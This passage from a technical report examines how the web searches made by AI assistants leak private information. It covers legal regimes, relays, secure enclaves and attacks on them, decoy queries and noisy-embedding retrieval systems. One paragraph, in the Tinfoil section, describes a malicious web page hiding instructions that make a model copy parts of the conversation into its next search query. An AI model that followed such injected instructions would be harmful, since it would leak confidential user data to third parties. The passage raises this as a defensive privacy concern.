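A court can also override a deletion policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and sought evidence of what ChatGPT had produced for users. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat within 30 days, but the order required it to keep chats that users had deleted, even though those users had no part in the lawsuit. The duty to keep saving new data ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to hold what it had already saved. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and other plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

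The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, or those using ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. Zero retention offers stronger protection than ordinary deletion because a court has nothing to preserve if the company never stores the data, unless it orders the company to start recording. Ordinary deletion after 30 days leaves a court a month to order the data preserved.

### When a query counts as health information

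HIPAA applies to US healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. It doesn't protect a patient who describes her own symptoms to a consumer chatbot. A hospital's search query is protected health information if it relates to a person's health, care or payment for care, and if it identifies the person or there is a reasonable basis to believe it could be used to identify them.

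The query "ritonavir triamcinolone epidural interaction" probably doesn't meet this definition by itself, because it concerns someone's health but could refer to any of thousands of people. If the assistant added the patient's name or the date of her injection, the hospital would need a business associate agreement with any company that handled the query on its behalf. This contract binds the company to HIPAA's rules. Google forbids US government customers from sending it health information covered by HIPAA without such an agreement.

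A hospital can take information outside HIPAA in two ways. It can have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small, or it can remove 18 types of identifier, including names, dates more precise than a year and most places smaller than a state. A hospital that removes the identifiers must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. An automatic filter can delete the listed identifiers quite easily, but it can't detect that only one person in the county has a particular disease.

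A hospital can comply with HIPAA and still disclose more to a search company than its patients would like, because the law's definition of protected health information does not cover everything that queries can reveal. For example, the company may be able to link a series of queries to one small clinic even if none of them is protected health information. US courts have also resisted broadening the definition. In 2024, a federal judge in Texas struck down government guidance that in some circumstances treated a visitor's IP address, combined with a visit to a public web page about a health condition, as protected information.

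### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, so it applies outside hospitals too. A query containing a coworker's name and what he decided about a product, as in the earlier Copilot example, is personal data. Under the principle of data minimisation, an organisation may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose, so including a name in a web search that doesn't need one is hard to justify.

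A hospital that uses a processor must sign a contract that restricts the processor to the hospital's instructions. Under the Bing grounding terms, however, Microsoft and the customer are independent controllers, so sending personal data to Bing is a disclosure to another organisation that will make its own decisions about that data. The hospital needs a legal basis for the disclosure, and for health data it must also satisfy one of the GDPR's stricter conditions. Microsoft's promises about queries make the disclosure safer, but they don't supply the legal basis. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025), a template for assessing privacy risks, leaves responsibility for meeting legal requirements with the customer.

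Microsoft could answer that the queries aren't personal data once they reach Bing, because it strips out the identifiers. The EU's highest court gave this kind of argument some support in September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking agency. The court held that coded data about people isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying them. But removing the account name doesn't help if the words of the query make someone identifiable, as they did with AOL's users.

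Transfers outside Europe need a further safeguard, such as an EU decision that the other country protects data adequately, or contract clauses approved by the European Commission. A customer can't assume that the location it chose for its AI model settles this, since the queries may go elsewhere. The model's location can also change. In April 2026, Office 365 IT Pros warned European administrators in *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?* (2026) that they might need to act quickly on "flex routing", a feature for periods of very high demand, because of their rules on where data may go. From May, according to itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, Microsoft made Anthropic's models available by default in some Office apps, with processing outside the EU Data Boundary. The DPA still applied in that case because Anthropic works as Microsoft's subcontractor.

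Organisations can back up the legal rules with a technical control. Microsoft's *DLP to safeguard sensitive data from external web search* (2026) describes one that stops Copilot from searching the web when a prompt contains types of sensitive data that an administrator has selected. Copilot then answers from the organisation's own files, if the licence allows. Administrators have to set it up themselves.

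### Lawyers' duties and the 2026 privilege rulings

American lawyers have a duty of confidentiality that covers all information relating to a client's case, even if others already know it. The American Bar Association's model rules require reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure. The official commentary also addresses something close to the mosaic effect by barring lawyers from disclosing harmless-looking information that could reasonably lead someone else to discover what is confidential. A lawyer may discuss a hypothetical case only if the listener is unlikely to work out who the client is. A search query is a similar kind of disclosure. "Limitation period for defective pacemaker claims in Ohio" is probably acceptable from a large firm, but adding the manufacturer's name could reveal an unfiled lawsuit.

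Attorney-client privilege, a narrower protection, prevents an opponent from forcing a client or lawyer to reveal confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. Two American rulings in February 2026 addressed whether using an AI tool affects this and related protections.

In United States v. Heppner, a businessman accused of fraud used the consumer version of Claude to prepare documents about his defence, which he later gave to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that the documents were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to others, including the government. The documents also didn't qualify as work product, a separate protection for material prepared for a lawsuit, because his lawyers hadn't told him to create them.

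In Warner v. Gilbarco, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result for a woman representing herself in an employment case. Her former employer wanted records of her ChatGPT use. The judge treated them as work product and held that she had not given up that protection by using the tool, because sharing material with ChatGPT was not the same as sharing it with her opponent.

The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because Heppner had lawyers but acted without their direction, while Warner was doing the legal work herself. Neither judge had to decide how to treat a query that a law firm's assistant sends to a search engine. But under Rakoff's reasoning, the provider's terms matter. If they let the provider use queries for its own purposes, an opponent could argue that the firm had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. The firm would have a much better reply if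 the provider had promised to keep queries confidential.

### Are contracts enough?

There is a good case for relying on contracts to protect search queries. Hospitals, law firms and banks already store their emails, patient records and draft contracts with cloud companies, and a search for two drug names reveals very little compared with a mailbox. Large providers also have strong reasons to keep their promises, since a breach could bring lawsuits, fines and the loss of business customers. A contract costs little, works with the best search engines and doesn't affect the quality of the answers. Most of the technical methods lack at least one of these advantages. If a doctor's assistant sends a drug query without the patient's name under Microsoft's six commitments, the remaining risk to the patient seems small.

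But search queries often don't have the same protection as email. The DPA covers the hospital's mailbox, while its search queries fall under separate terms, sometimes with a company that considers itself free to decide how to use them. Even a full data agreement can permit more than a customer expects. Under the terms for Dragon Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for doctors, customers instruct Microsoft to use their data to train AI models, including through human review. They also instruct it to remove identifying details from patient information, which it may then use for any lawful purpose. Microsoft tells customers who disagree not to use the product.

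The terms also change often. Between August 2025 and August 2026, Microsoft spelled out one exclusion, added six promises, attached liability to them and excluded another service. Some of those changes helped customers, but an organisation would have had to keep checking the terms to know which rules applied to its queries.

A contract works mainly by punishing breaches that someone discovers, and misuse of search queries is unlikely to be discovered. If a search company's employee noticed a bank's searches about Fabrikam and bought shares before a takeover, the bank might see the price rise without ever learning why. Even if the bank found out, the contract would limit its compensation, and the money wouldn't restore the secret. A contract with clear limits on use, a short retention period and no identifiers is probably adequate for an ordinary drug query. But when the subject of the query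 is itself the secret, the bank would be relying on a promise it can't check.

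## Hiding who is asking with relays and secure hardware

Relays and secure hardware keep the asker's name from reaching the search company, whereas under a contract the company still learns who is asking and promises not to misuse that information. Because the company still receives the query as readable text, relays and secure hardware work with ordinary search engines and needn't make the results worse.

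### How a relay separates the name from the question

A relay is a server that passes on messages it can't read. Suppose the doctor's assistant sends a search through one:

1. The assistant encrypts the query so that only the search provider can read it, then sends it to the relay.
2. The relay operator sees the hospital's internet address but not the query. It forwards the encrypted query from its own address.
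3. The search provider decrypts the query and sees its words, but the only address it sees is the relay's. It encrypts the results and returns them to the relay.
4. The relay passes the results to the assistant, which decrypts them.

The relay operator knows who sent the query, and the search provider sees its contents. Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP) is an internet standard for such relays.

That arrangement needs the search provider's cooperation, because the provider has to decrypt the queries. PEAS, an older research system described in *CYCLOSA* (Pires, Goltzsche and colleagues, 2018), avoided this by using two servers. The first server can identify the user but can't read the query. The second, which can't identify the user, reads the query and submits it to an ordinary search engine. Tor, the best-known anonymity network, passes each message through several relays, each of which removes one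 layer of encryption. Pires and colleagues found that Tor added several seconds to a search, so an assistant making five searches in a row would incur that delay five times.

All these systems fail if the separate parties compare records. A relay that belongs to the search provider therefore adds almost nothing. Google uses outside companies, Cloudflare and Fastly, as relays for Private AI Compute, its cloud service for processing sensitive data from phones. The security firm NCC Group, which Google hired to review the service, concluded in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) that Google and a relay company could together identify a user. The reviewers thought a court order was more likely to bring this about than voluntary cooperation, which would break the relay company's contract and damage both firms' reputations. Privacy still depends on promises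 when the relay is an outside company, but both companies would have to break them, or a court would have to compel both.

### Accounts, crowds and timing

Hiding the internet address doesn't help if the query arrives with a customer's account key, which commercial search services usually require. Many users can share a key, or the server can use blind signatures, which let it approve a request without being able to recognise it later. Google uses these to limit how many requests each device makes.

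In a toy version, all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 33. The approving server signs a number by raising it to a secret exponent, 7. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the power 3, which gives back the original number.

- The phone picks a token, 5, and a random blinding number, 2. It sends the server 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7.
- The server checks that the device is genuine and hasn't made too many requests. It signs the 7, and 7⁷ leaves a remainder of 28.
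- The phone divides by its blinding number and gets 14, which is the server's signature on 5.
- Later, the phone presents 5 and 14 to the relay. The relay calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, so the signature is valid.

The server never saw 5 or 14, so it can't tell which device the token came from. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes it impractical to work out the secret power.

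Even when the account is hidden, a relay conceals a user only among its other users. If a hospital sends every search through its own gateway, the search provider can't tell which doctor asked, but it still knows which hospital did. A relay shared by thousands of hospitals hides the hospital too, if enough of them search at about the same time.

Timing can shrink that crowd. If the relay's records show a message from the hospital at 10:02:14 and the provider's show a query about ritonavir an instant later, someone with both records can connect them. Suppose a relay has 10,000 users, and each has a 1% chance of being active in any given second. One query leaves about 100 candidates. If a second query clearly belongs to the same task, only about one other user is likely to have been active both times, and after a third, probably only the doctor remains. Matching records this way is much easier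 when an AI assistant sends several related queries for each question than when a person types one.

Anderson and colleagues found similar risks in Google's system. Someone who is the only user at a given moment can't be hidden among others, and someone who regularly uploads large documents or always sends two requests together may be recognizable by that pattern. They rated the weakness as hard to exploit. Google replied that the number of users adds enough noise to make matching difficult. Random delays or dummy traffic would help further but would slow the assistant or cost money.

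### What a secure enclave adds

A relay doesn't protect the doctor from the company that runs her assistant. Some machine has to read the conversation to write the query, and whoever operates that machine can normally read the conversation too. Cryptography can't yet solve this in practice, because computing on encrypted data is far too slow for a modern language model.

A secure enclave is an isolated area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks other software on the machine from it, including the software that the cloud company uses to manage the machine. But a user on the other side of the internet needs some evidence that the enclave exists and is running the right program. Remote attestation supplies it. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* sets out how the company's software checks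 an enclave before sending it anything:

1. It requests a report from the enclave. The report contains a fingerprint of the program that is running, and the processor signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's maker.
2. It checks the signature against the maker's published certificate.
3. It looks up the fingerprint of the program that Tinfoil published in a public log, and compares the two.
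4. It opens an encrypted connection using a key named in the report, so that only this enclave can read the messages.

If any check fails, the software sends nothing. The user has to trust the chip's maker and the published program instead of the operator's promise about what its servers do. A matching fingerprint proves only that the program is the one Tinfoil published, so someone still has to read its code to find out whether it leaks data.

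### X-Search and CYCLOSA

Researchers put search relays inside enclaves years before AI assistants needed them. *X-SEARCH* (Ben Mokhtar, Boutet and colleagues, 2017) ran its relay in an Intel SGX enclave. Unlike PEAS, it needed only one server, because the server's operator couldn't see the queries passing through it.

Ben Mokhtar and colleagues also wanted to stop re-identification attacks, in which a search engine compares an anonymous query with profiles it built from users' past searches. People keep searching for the same kinds of things, so the engine can often guess who is asking. X-Search combined each query with old queries from other users, and the enclave filtered out the unwanted results. With two old queries added, a user still received more than 80% of the results that the real query alone would have returned.

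CYCLOSA removed the central relay. Each user's browser extension forwarded other people's searches from inside an enclave on that user's computer, so the user couldn't read them. It sent more decoy queries when the real query was sensitive or resembled the user's earlier searches. The decoys took separate routes, so their results didn't mix with the real ones. In tests on AOL's search logs, Pires and colleagues measured a re-identification rate of 4% and response times below a second, about 13 times faster than Tor.

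Pires and colleagues gave a practical reason for spreading the searches out. When they sent many queries from one place, Google took them for a bot and made them solve a puzzle. Commercial search services for AI avoid this problem because they expect automated queries and charge for them.

Both systems are now mainly of historical interest. SGX gave their enclaves only about 90 to 128 megabytes of fast protected memory, enough for a relay but not for a large language model. Newer technologies, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia has added similar protection to its AI chips. Intel will drop SGX from its server processors after the Xeon 7, according to LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026).

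### Tinfoil's private web search

Tinfoil sells access to AI models that run in enclaves. It added web search to these models using a design it published in January 2026 and updated in June. The description below is the company's own account, though it publishes the code for outsiders to inspect.

The user's software encrypts the conversation and sends it to a model inside an enclave. If the model needs to search, a search agent that also runs in an enclave opens an encrypted connection to Exa, a search company with its own index. The agent identifies itself with a key that all Tinfoil users share. Exa runs the search and returns the results to the enclave, under a zero-retention agreement.

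| Party | What it sees | What it doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | The user's account and internet address; the time and size of each request | The conversation, the query and the results |
| Exa | The query, the shared key, the enclave's address and the time | The user's account and internet address |

Tinfoil rejected having each user's device run the searches because that would expose the device's address and require a personal key, which would also identify the user. It also rejected asking users to approve every query, because one prompt can trigger several and people would soon stop reading them. That makes sense for a general chatbot, but a lawyer researching an unfiled lawsuit might gladly approve each query.

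To measure how often queries contain personal data, Tinfoil took 8,976 user messages from a collection of customer-support conversations. Its search model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote queries for 1,955 of them (22%). A second model, used as a filter, flagged 55 of these queries (about 3%) for containing details such as bank account numbers, vehicle registrations and passport numbers. In most of these cases, the user had asked the assistant to verify the number. Tinfoil then had Claude Opus 4.5 check the filter's decisions, and counted four false alarms and two missed queries. In a separate test on 1,000 texts that contained personal data, the filter caught 95%.

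The 3% figure is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own test, which used another AI model as the judge and customer-support messages rather than medical notes. There is also no reason for the filter to flag a query when the sensitive part is its topic.

The filter has also become more permissive since the test. It originally blocked any query in which it found personal data. Tinfoil's current developer documentation describes a filter that deletes the details it detects and sends the rest, and that allows names on their own. It doesn't check the addresses of web pages that the model asks to open. Developers have to switch the filter on for each request, as Tinfoil's *Web search* guide explains. A hospital that built an assistant on this service could therefore send a patient's name to Exa with the filter running. (Tinfoil forbids customers to send it health information covered by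 HIPAA without a written agreement.)

The design's main weakness, which Tinfoil acknowledges, is timing. Tinfoil knows when each account was active and Exa knows when each query arrived, so a court that compelled both companies to hand over their records could match them. Tinfoil says it has few enough users for this to work. It argues that an OHTTP relay wouldn't help because someone could still match the times, and that seems right while it has few users. In a later FAQ, Tinfoil describes the shared key as "not a guarantee of anonymity" and advises people who can't share queries with another company for confidentiality reasons to leave web search off.

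The enclave also doesn't detect queries that leak private information. A malicious web page could contain hidden instructions for the model to include parts of the conversation in its next search, and the enclave would encrypt that search and send it to Exa as usual. Tinfoil first considered this a minor risk because Exa returns reputable sources, but now offers an optional filter for such pages.

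### What Apple and Google do when a question needs the web

Apple runs its larger AI models in Private Cloud Compute, a system of protected servers. Apple promises that the system keeps no data after answering a request and that Apple staff can't see the requests. In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres.

But if a question to Siri needs current information, Apple's separate search terms apply. According to Apple's *Search & Privacy*, dated October 2026, the request or part of it may go to Apple, which may store it. Apple labels searches with a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't linked to the user's account. Apple can use the searches to improve its search models unless the user opts out, and may send a random sample to other search tools for evaluation. The changing identifier makes it hard to assemble the months-long trail that exposed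 AOL's users. Still, a doctor who has read only about Private Cloud Compute could reasonably believe that Apple keeps nothing, when it may keep her question about ritonavir.

Google is less clear about web searches. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) promises that no user data leaves the protected environment "without explicit user intent or action", but doesn't explain whether asking a question that needs the web would count. The first features to use the service mostly worked with information already on the phone. BGR's *Google Finally Introduces Its Own Version Of Apple's Private Cloud Compute* reports that they included Magic Cue, which finds relevant details in a user's messages and calendar, and summaries of voice recordings.

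Google's attestation also offered less protection against Google itself when NCC Group reviewed it. The user's phone relied on a central Google system to check the enclaves. Anderson and colleagues judged the protection against a rogue employee to be strong, but concluded that Google as an organisation could still access the data if it chose to. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

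### Attacks on enclaves

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the latest Intel and AMD enclaves. The attacker places a small device between a server's memory and its motherboard and records the encrypted data passing through. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so repeated patterns reveal information about secrets inside the enclave. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this predictable encryption as a major cause of both TEE.fail and an earlier attack, Battering RAM, and notes that a fix requires new hardware. The researchers could use TEE.fail to extract attestation keys, which would let an attacker's machine pass as a genuine enclave. SecurityWeek reports that they also broke the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, because it relies on the processor's attestation.

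The chip makers didn't dispute the results. In its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement, Intel repeated its position that its products aren't designed to withstand this type of physical attack. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same view and said it didn't plan a fix. It also reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

Another physical attack followed in September 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a cheap device that makes a server silently discard some of the data it writes to memory. The processor then reads old data as if it were new, because the encryption doesn't show how recent the data is. They used this to forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX.

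Guarded data centres make such attacks much harder, because the attacker has to open the server. But the people who can most easily do so work for the company that runs the data centre, and an enclave is meant to remove the need to trust that company. An enclave therefore makes spying by its own host harder and more conspicuous, but not impossible, because fitting a device to the right server takes far more effort than copying a log file.

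Some attacks need only software, not physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes one on AMD's SEV-SNP that lets whoever controls the host machine read the enclave's memory or forge its attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another, which extracts a root secret that attestation depends on from an older generation of AMD server chips. Tinfoil's FAQ states that public attacks on its hardware "generally require physical access", but these two don't. Tinfoil's software can refuse to connect to an enclave whose firmware is known to be vulnerable, but only after someone has disclosed the problem.

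Another weakness of attestation is that it shows which program is running, but not on whose machine or in which building. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection from the intended server to a compromised one without the user noticing. None of the seven methods they tested for tying the attestation to the connection prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

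Apple has tried to reduce its dependence on any one chip maker. Its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, which should make it harder to add an unknown server unnoticed. For the most sensitive components, attestation has to trace back to at least two independent manufacturers, so forging one company's signature isn't enough. Smaller companies that rent their servers may find this difficult to copy.

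These attacks matter more for an AI assistant than for a simple relay. Someone who breaks into a relay that handles only encrypted queries learns who was searching and when, but someone who breaks into an enclave that runs the model may get the whole conversation, including everything the model kept out of its queries.

### When the query identifies the asker

No relay or enclave can hide a name that is in the query. If a doctor's assistant searches for a patient by name and town, the search provider learns whom the question is about. An engineer who searches for an error message containing an unreleased product's code name also reveals the company to anyone who knows that name. A series of queries, read together, can also narrow down the company, as happened with MediConn.

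Anonymity helps most when many people could have asked the same question, as with the doctor's search for a drug interaction. It helps much less for the bank planning to buy Fabrikam. A relay can hide the bank's identity from the search provider, but a burst of searches about Fabrikam's debts, its largest shareholders and the competition rules for its industry still suggests that somebody is preparing a bid. A dishonest employee at the search provider could exploit that information without knowing which bank is involved.

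## Hiding the question among decoys or noise

A bank that wants to research Fabrikam without revealing its interest could also search for nine other companies. If its software sends the real query with k decoys and the search provider has no reason to suspect one query more than another, the provider has a 1 in k + 1 chance of guessing the real one, or 10% with nine decoys. Often the provider does have such a reason, which improves its odds. The software discards the decoys' results, so they don't affect the answer, and the provider doesn't have to cooperate or even know about the decoys.

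### TrackMeNot and GooPIR

TrackMeNot, a browser extension released in 2006 after the AOL leak, runs fake searches in the background. Its first version built them from a fixed list of words. Toubiana, Subramanian and Nissenbaum (2011) acknowledge in *TrackMeNot* that a search engine could therefore tell that any query containing a word outside the list was real. Later versions took phrases from news feeds, copied the timing of the user's own searches and clicked on some of the results.

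GooPIR joins the real search terms to fake ones with the word OR, then picks out the relevant results on the user's computer. It is based on a design by Domingo‐Ferrer, Solanas and Castellà‐Roca (2009) for search engines that don't cooperate. The search engine's operator can tell that each GooPIR query contains a real search, whereas any given TrackMeNot query may be fake.

### How prior knowledge defeats nine decoys

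Suppose the doctor works at an HIV clinic, and her software hides "ritonavir triamcinolone interaction" among nine decoys such as "cheap flights to Lisbon" and "used car prices". The software was equally likely to produce any of the ten as a decoy. But the provider knows from past searches that the clinic is 100 times more likely than an average customer to ask about ritonavir, and no more likely to ask about the other nine. The real query gets a weight of 100 and each decoy a weight of 1, so the probability that the ritonavir query is real is 100 / (100 + 9), or about 92%. To bring that back down to 10%, the software would need 900 such decoys.

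*SimAttack* (2016) tested this kind of attack on AOL's search logs, concentrating on active users. The attacker builds a profile from each person's earlier searches and scores a new query by how many words it shares with them. Against GooPIR with one decoy, the attack identified 60.2% of the real queries. With seven decoys, when a blind guess would be right 12.5% of the time, it still identified 50.6%. Against TrackMeNot, it found 45.3% of the real queries, and 87.1% of the queries it labelled as real were. (That attacker knew which news feeds supplied the decoys. Without this knowledge, the figures were 36.8% and 62.4%.)

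The attack depends heavily on the attacker's profile of the user. When the attacker had only 5% of each user's search history, its success against seven GooPIR decoys fell to 19.3%. Decoys therefore protect a new customer, or someone asking about an unfamiliar subject, much better than a specialist who has searched for the same things for years.

An attacker can also pick out the fakes without a profile if they look unnatural. People tend to search for related things in a row, while TrackMeNot picked its queries at random. Al-Rfou', Jannen and Patwardhan (2012), in *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, grouped queries by meaning and labelled the largest group as real. In two one-day logs, every query they labelled real was real, though they found only 15% and 25% of the real ones. The method failed on their longest log, of 600 queries, because the fakes had formed groups of their own. The test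 involved only three people, but the short logs resemble an AI assistant's searches, which are a few closely related queries in a quick burst.

*Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) reports some progress on making fake queries look natural. A classifier distinguished the paper's disguised queries from real AOL queries with 78.3% accuracy, which was lower than for TrackMeNot's queries. About two-thirds of the 370 test queries were real, so a classifier that labeled every query real would have scored 67%.

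### Decoys written by language models

A language model can write decoys that suit the person asking. If all nine of the clinic's decoys are typical questions for an HIV clinic, each gets the same weight as the real one, and the provider's chance of guessing right returns to 10%. But the provider then knows that the question is about HIV treatment. Toubiana and colleagues noted long before language models that hiding a query's topic takes many more decoys than hiding the query among others on the same topic. Decoys about HIV give little protection to the doctor, whose secret is largely the topic. For the bank, nine plausible takeover targets in the same industry could hide the real one well.

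Jeong and colleagues had a language model write decoy prompts and tested them on the research agents described earlier, whose website visits reveal what the user asked. For each real prompt, the model wrote others on related subjects but with a different purpose. For a question about helping a friend with depression, a decoy might compare yoga and meditation for better sleep. The agent then researched all the prompts in parallel. The table shows how closely the attacker's reconstruction matched the real prompt, as scored by an AI judge.

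| Decoys per real prompt | Visits mixed, each prompt's order kept | All visits shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.415 | – |
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.285 |
| 3 | 0.210 | 0.235 |
| 5 | 0.175 | 0.220 |

The first decoy provided most of the protection, and shuffling the visits more thoroughly helped the attacker, if anything. Decoys were less effective at hiding who the user was. When they came from an invented person with conflicting traits, the attacker's score fell by 24% for traits related to the user's occupation, 8% for demographic traits and not at all for behavioural traits. Each decoy also takes as much work as a real piece of research, so adding five multiplies the work by six. This attacker saw only the names of websites, but a search provider sees the queries, which should make it easier to tell the real task from the decoys.

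*PromptPET* (2026) takes an approach closer to GooPIR's. When software can't safely delete or change details because they matter too much to the answer, PromptPET keeps them and adds other plausible details. The doctor's assistant might ask about ritonavir and two unrelated drugs in one query. This keeps the query useful, but a provider that knows the doctor works at an HIV clinic can still guess which drug she cares about.

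Language models therefore fix the most obvious flaw in the old decoys, but attackers can use language models too, and nobody can predict how much a given set of decoys will hide.

### Wally's decoys in a crowd

Toledo, Danezis and Goldberg (2016) showed in *Lower-Cost ϵ-Private Information Retrieval* why decoys alone can't offer a mathematical guarantee. If someone requests ten records from a database, its operator knows with certainty that she didn't want any of the others. Anonymity alone also fails. If only one bank is likely to be interested in Fabrikam, a single anonymous query about it confirms the suspicion that the bank is interested. But when many people send decoys through an anonymity network, a query about Fabrikam could be anybody's decoy. Similarly, in SimAttack's results, the share of the attacker's identifications that were correct fell from 87.1% to 14.7% when TrackMeNot's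 traffic also went through an anonymity network.

Researchers at Apple turned this combination into a search system, which Asi, Boemer and colleagues (2024) describe in *Wally*. It works in fixed periods called epochs:

1. The server sorts its documents into clusters by meaning and gives every user's device a list of the cluster centres.
2. The device turns the query into an embedding and finds the nearest cluster. It encrypts the embedding with homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it can't read.
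3. The device also creates a small random number of fake queries, each for a randomly chosen cluster.
4. It sends each query, real or fake, separately through an anonymity network at a random moment in the epoch.
5. The server scores the documents in the requested cluster without decrypting the embedding, and returns the encrypted scores.
6. The device decrypts the scores for its real query and ignores the rest. If the documents are too large to send along with the scores, it fetches the best one in a second epoch, with more fakes.

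The server learns only how many requests each cluster received. If the cluster on HIV drugs received 2,003 requests, the server can't tell whether any given one is the doctor's or a fake from a stranger's device.

Asi and colleagues randomize the number of fakes in a way that lets them prove a limit on what the server learns. In their main setting, whatever the server sees in one epoch would have been almost as likely if the doctor had asked something else. The two probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11, apart from a failure probability of around one in 67 million. If the provider had put the chance that she was asking about HIV drugs at 10%, what the server sees in one epoch could raise that to about 11%.

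This protection requires few fakes per user, because each user's fakes also protect everyone else. With 256 clusters and 500,000 users per epoch, Asi and colleagues put the average at fewer than two fakes per user, though the formula in their proof gives about three. They tested the system on 3.2 million web documents and compared it with Tiptoe, which hides the query completely by computing over the whole collection. For the quality score, each search gets 1 if it ranks the right document first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on, and these values are averaged.

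| System | Data per query | Queries per second on 10,000 processor cores | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wally, searching one cluster | 0.56 MB | 25,974 | 0.12 |
| Wally, searching five clusters | 2.6 MB | 6,667 | 0.18 |
| Tiptoe (estimated) | 17.4 MB | 909 | 0.11 |

Pacmann, a system that follows links between similar documents, scored 0.26 and handled more queries per second (34,482). But it needs 61.6 MB of data per query and 614 MB of storage on each user's device.

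Wally's main drawback for an AI assistant is the wait. Epochs in this test lasted between 20 seconds and two minutes, and up to six minutes with 100 million documents. That delay is fine for Apple's example, in which phones look up information about photos in the background, but a doctor whose assistant makes five searches in a row could wait ten minutes.

The guarantee also needs a very large crowd, because the number of fakes each user must send rises as the crowd shrinks. With 1,000 users instead of 500,000, each would have to send 500 times as many. A search engine or phone maker can gather such a crowd, but a company that sells software to a few hundred clinics probably can't. As with relays, the guarantee also depends on the anonymity network not sharing its records with the server. Some users may run altered software that sends no fakes. If up to 10% of users might do so, the others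 can make up for it by sending 11% more fakes.

### Metric differential privacy

Another approach is to send a single blurred query instead of hiding it among decoys. The usual way to measure the protection is metric differential privacy, a guarantee that similar queries produce nearly indistinguishable outputs. A blurring method M satisfies it if, for any two queries x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs:

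Pr[M(x) in S] ≤ exp(ε·d(x,x′))·Pr[M(x′) in S]

Here d(x,x′) is the distance between the two queries, for instance between their embeddings. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

The guarantee hides small differences between queries but not the general topic. Suppose ε is 10, and the query about ritonavir and triamcinolone is at a distance of 0.05 from the same query about cobicistat, the other drug that boosts HIV medicines. The limit is exp(10 × 0.05) = exp(0.5), or about 1.65. If the provider at first thought the two queries equally likely, the blurred query could make it at most 62% sure of one of them. For a query about football scores, at a distance of 1, the limit is exp(10), or about 22,000, so the provider could become 99.995% sure that the doctor was asking about drugs and not football.

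### RemoteRAG

Blurring a query makes the search less accurate. In *RemoteRAG*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) get round this by using the blurred query only to draw up a shortlist:

1. The user's computer turns the query into an embedding and adds noise, by moving it a small random distance in a random direction.
2. It sends the noisy embedding to the server, which finds the documents closest to it. The shortlist is long enough to include the documents closest to the real query too.
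3. The computer also sends the real embedding, encrypted. The server scores the shortlisted documents against it without being able to read it.
4. The computer decrypts the scores and chooses the best documents.
5. It requests them openly, unless the choice would reveal more about the query than the noisy embedding already does. In that case it uses oblivious transfer, a protocol that lets the user receive some of the documents without the server learning which.

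With 100,000 documents and a shortlist of 160, a search for the best five took 0.67 seconds and 46.66 KB of data. Oblivious transfer raised the data to about 108 KB and barely changed the time. An unprotected search took about 3 milliseconds and 8 KB, while scoring all 100,000 documents under encryption took 2.72 hours and 1.43 GB. In the accuracy tests, with up to a million documents, the shortlist always contained every document that an ordinary search would have returned, so the protection did not reduce retrieval quality.

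The privacy results are much less impressive. The speed test used noise that moves the embedding by about 0.03. Cheng and colleagues tried to reconstruct queries from their embeddings, and their attack scored about 50 out of 100 for matching the original wording when there was no noise and about 30 with this amount. The score fell to around 10 only when the noise moved the embedding by 0.2, and more noise requires a longer shortlist, which takes more time and data.

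The formal guarantee is even weaker. In this design, ε is roughly the number of dimensions of the embedding divided by the size of the noise, here 768 / 0.03 = 25,600. For two queries 0.05 apart, the limit is exp(1,280), a number with more than 500 digits, so in practice it rules nothing out. The provider could guess the query without a reconstruction attack by computing the embeddings of a list of likely queries, such as every pair of drugs in a textbook, and finding the one closest to the noisy embedding. It also sees the shortlist, which in the doctor's case would be 160 documents about HIV drugs and steroids.

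RemoteRAG also requires the provider to share its embedding model so that users can compute embeddings themselves, and it doesn't support keyword search. Later systems, including the one by Hua and colleagues, have further developed the combination of a blurred query and an encrypted ranking.

### Sending blurred words to an ordinary search engine

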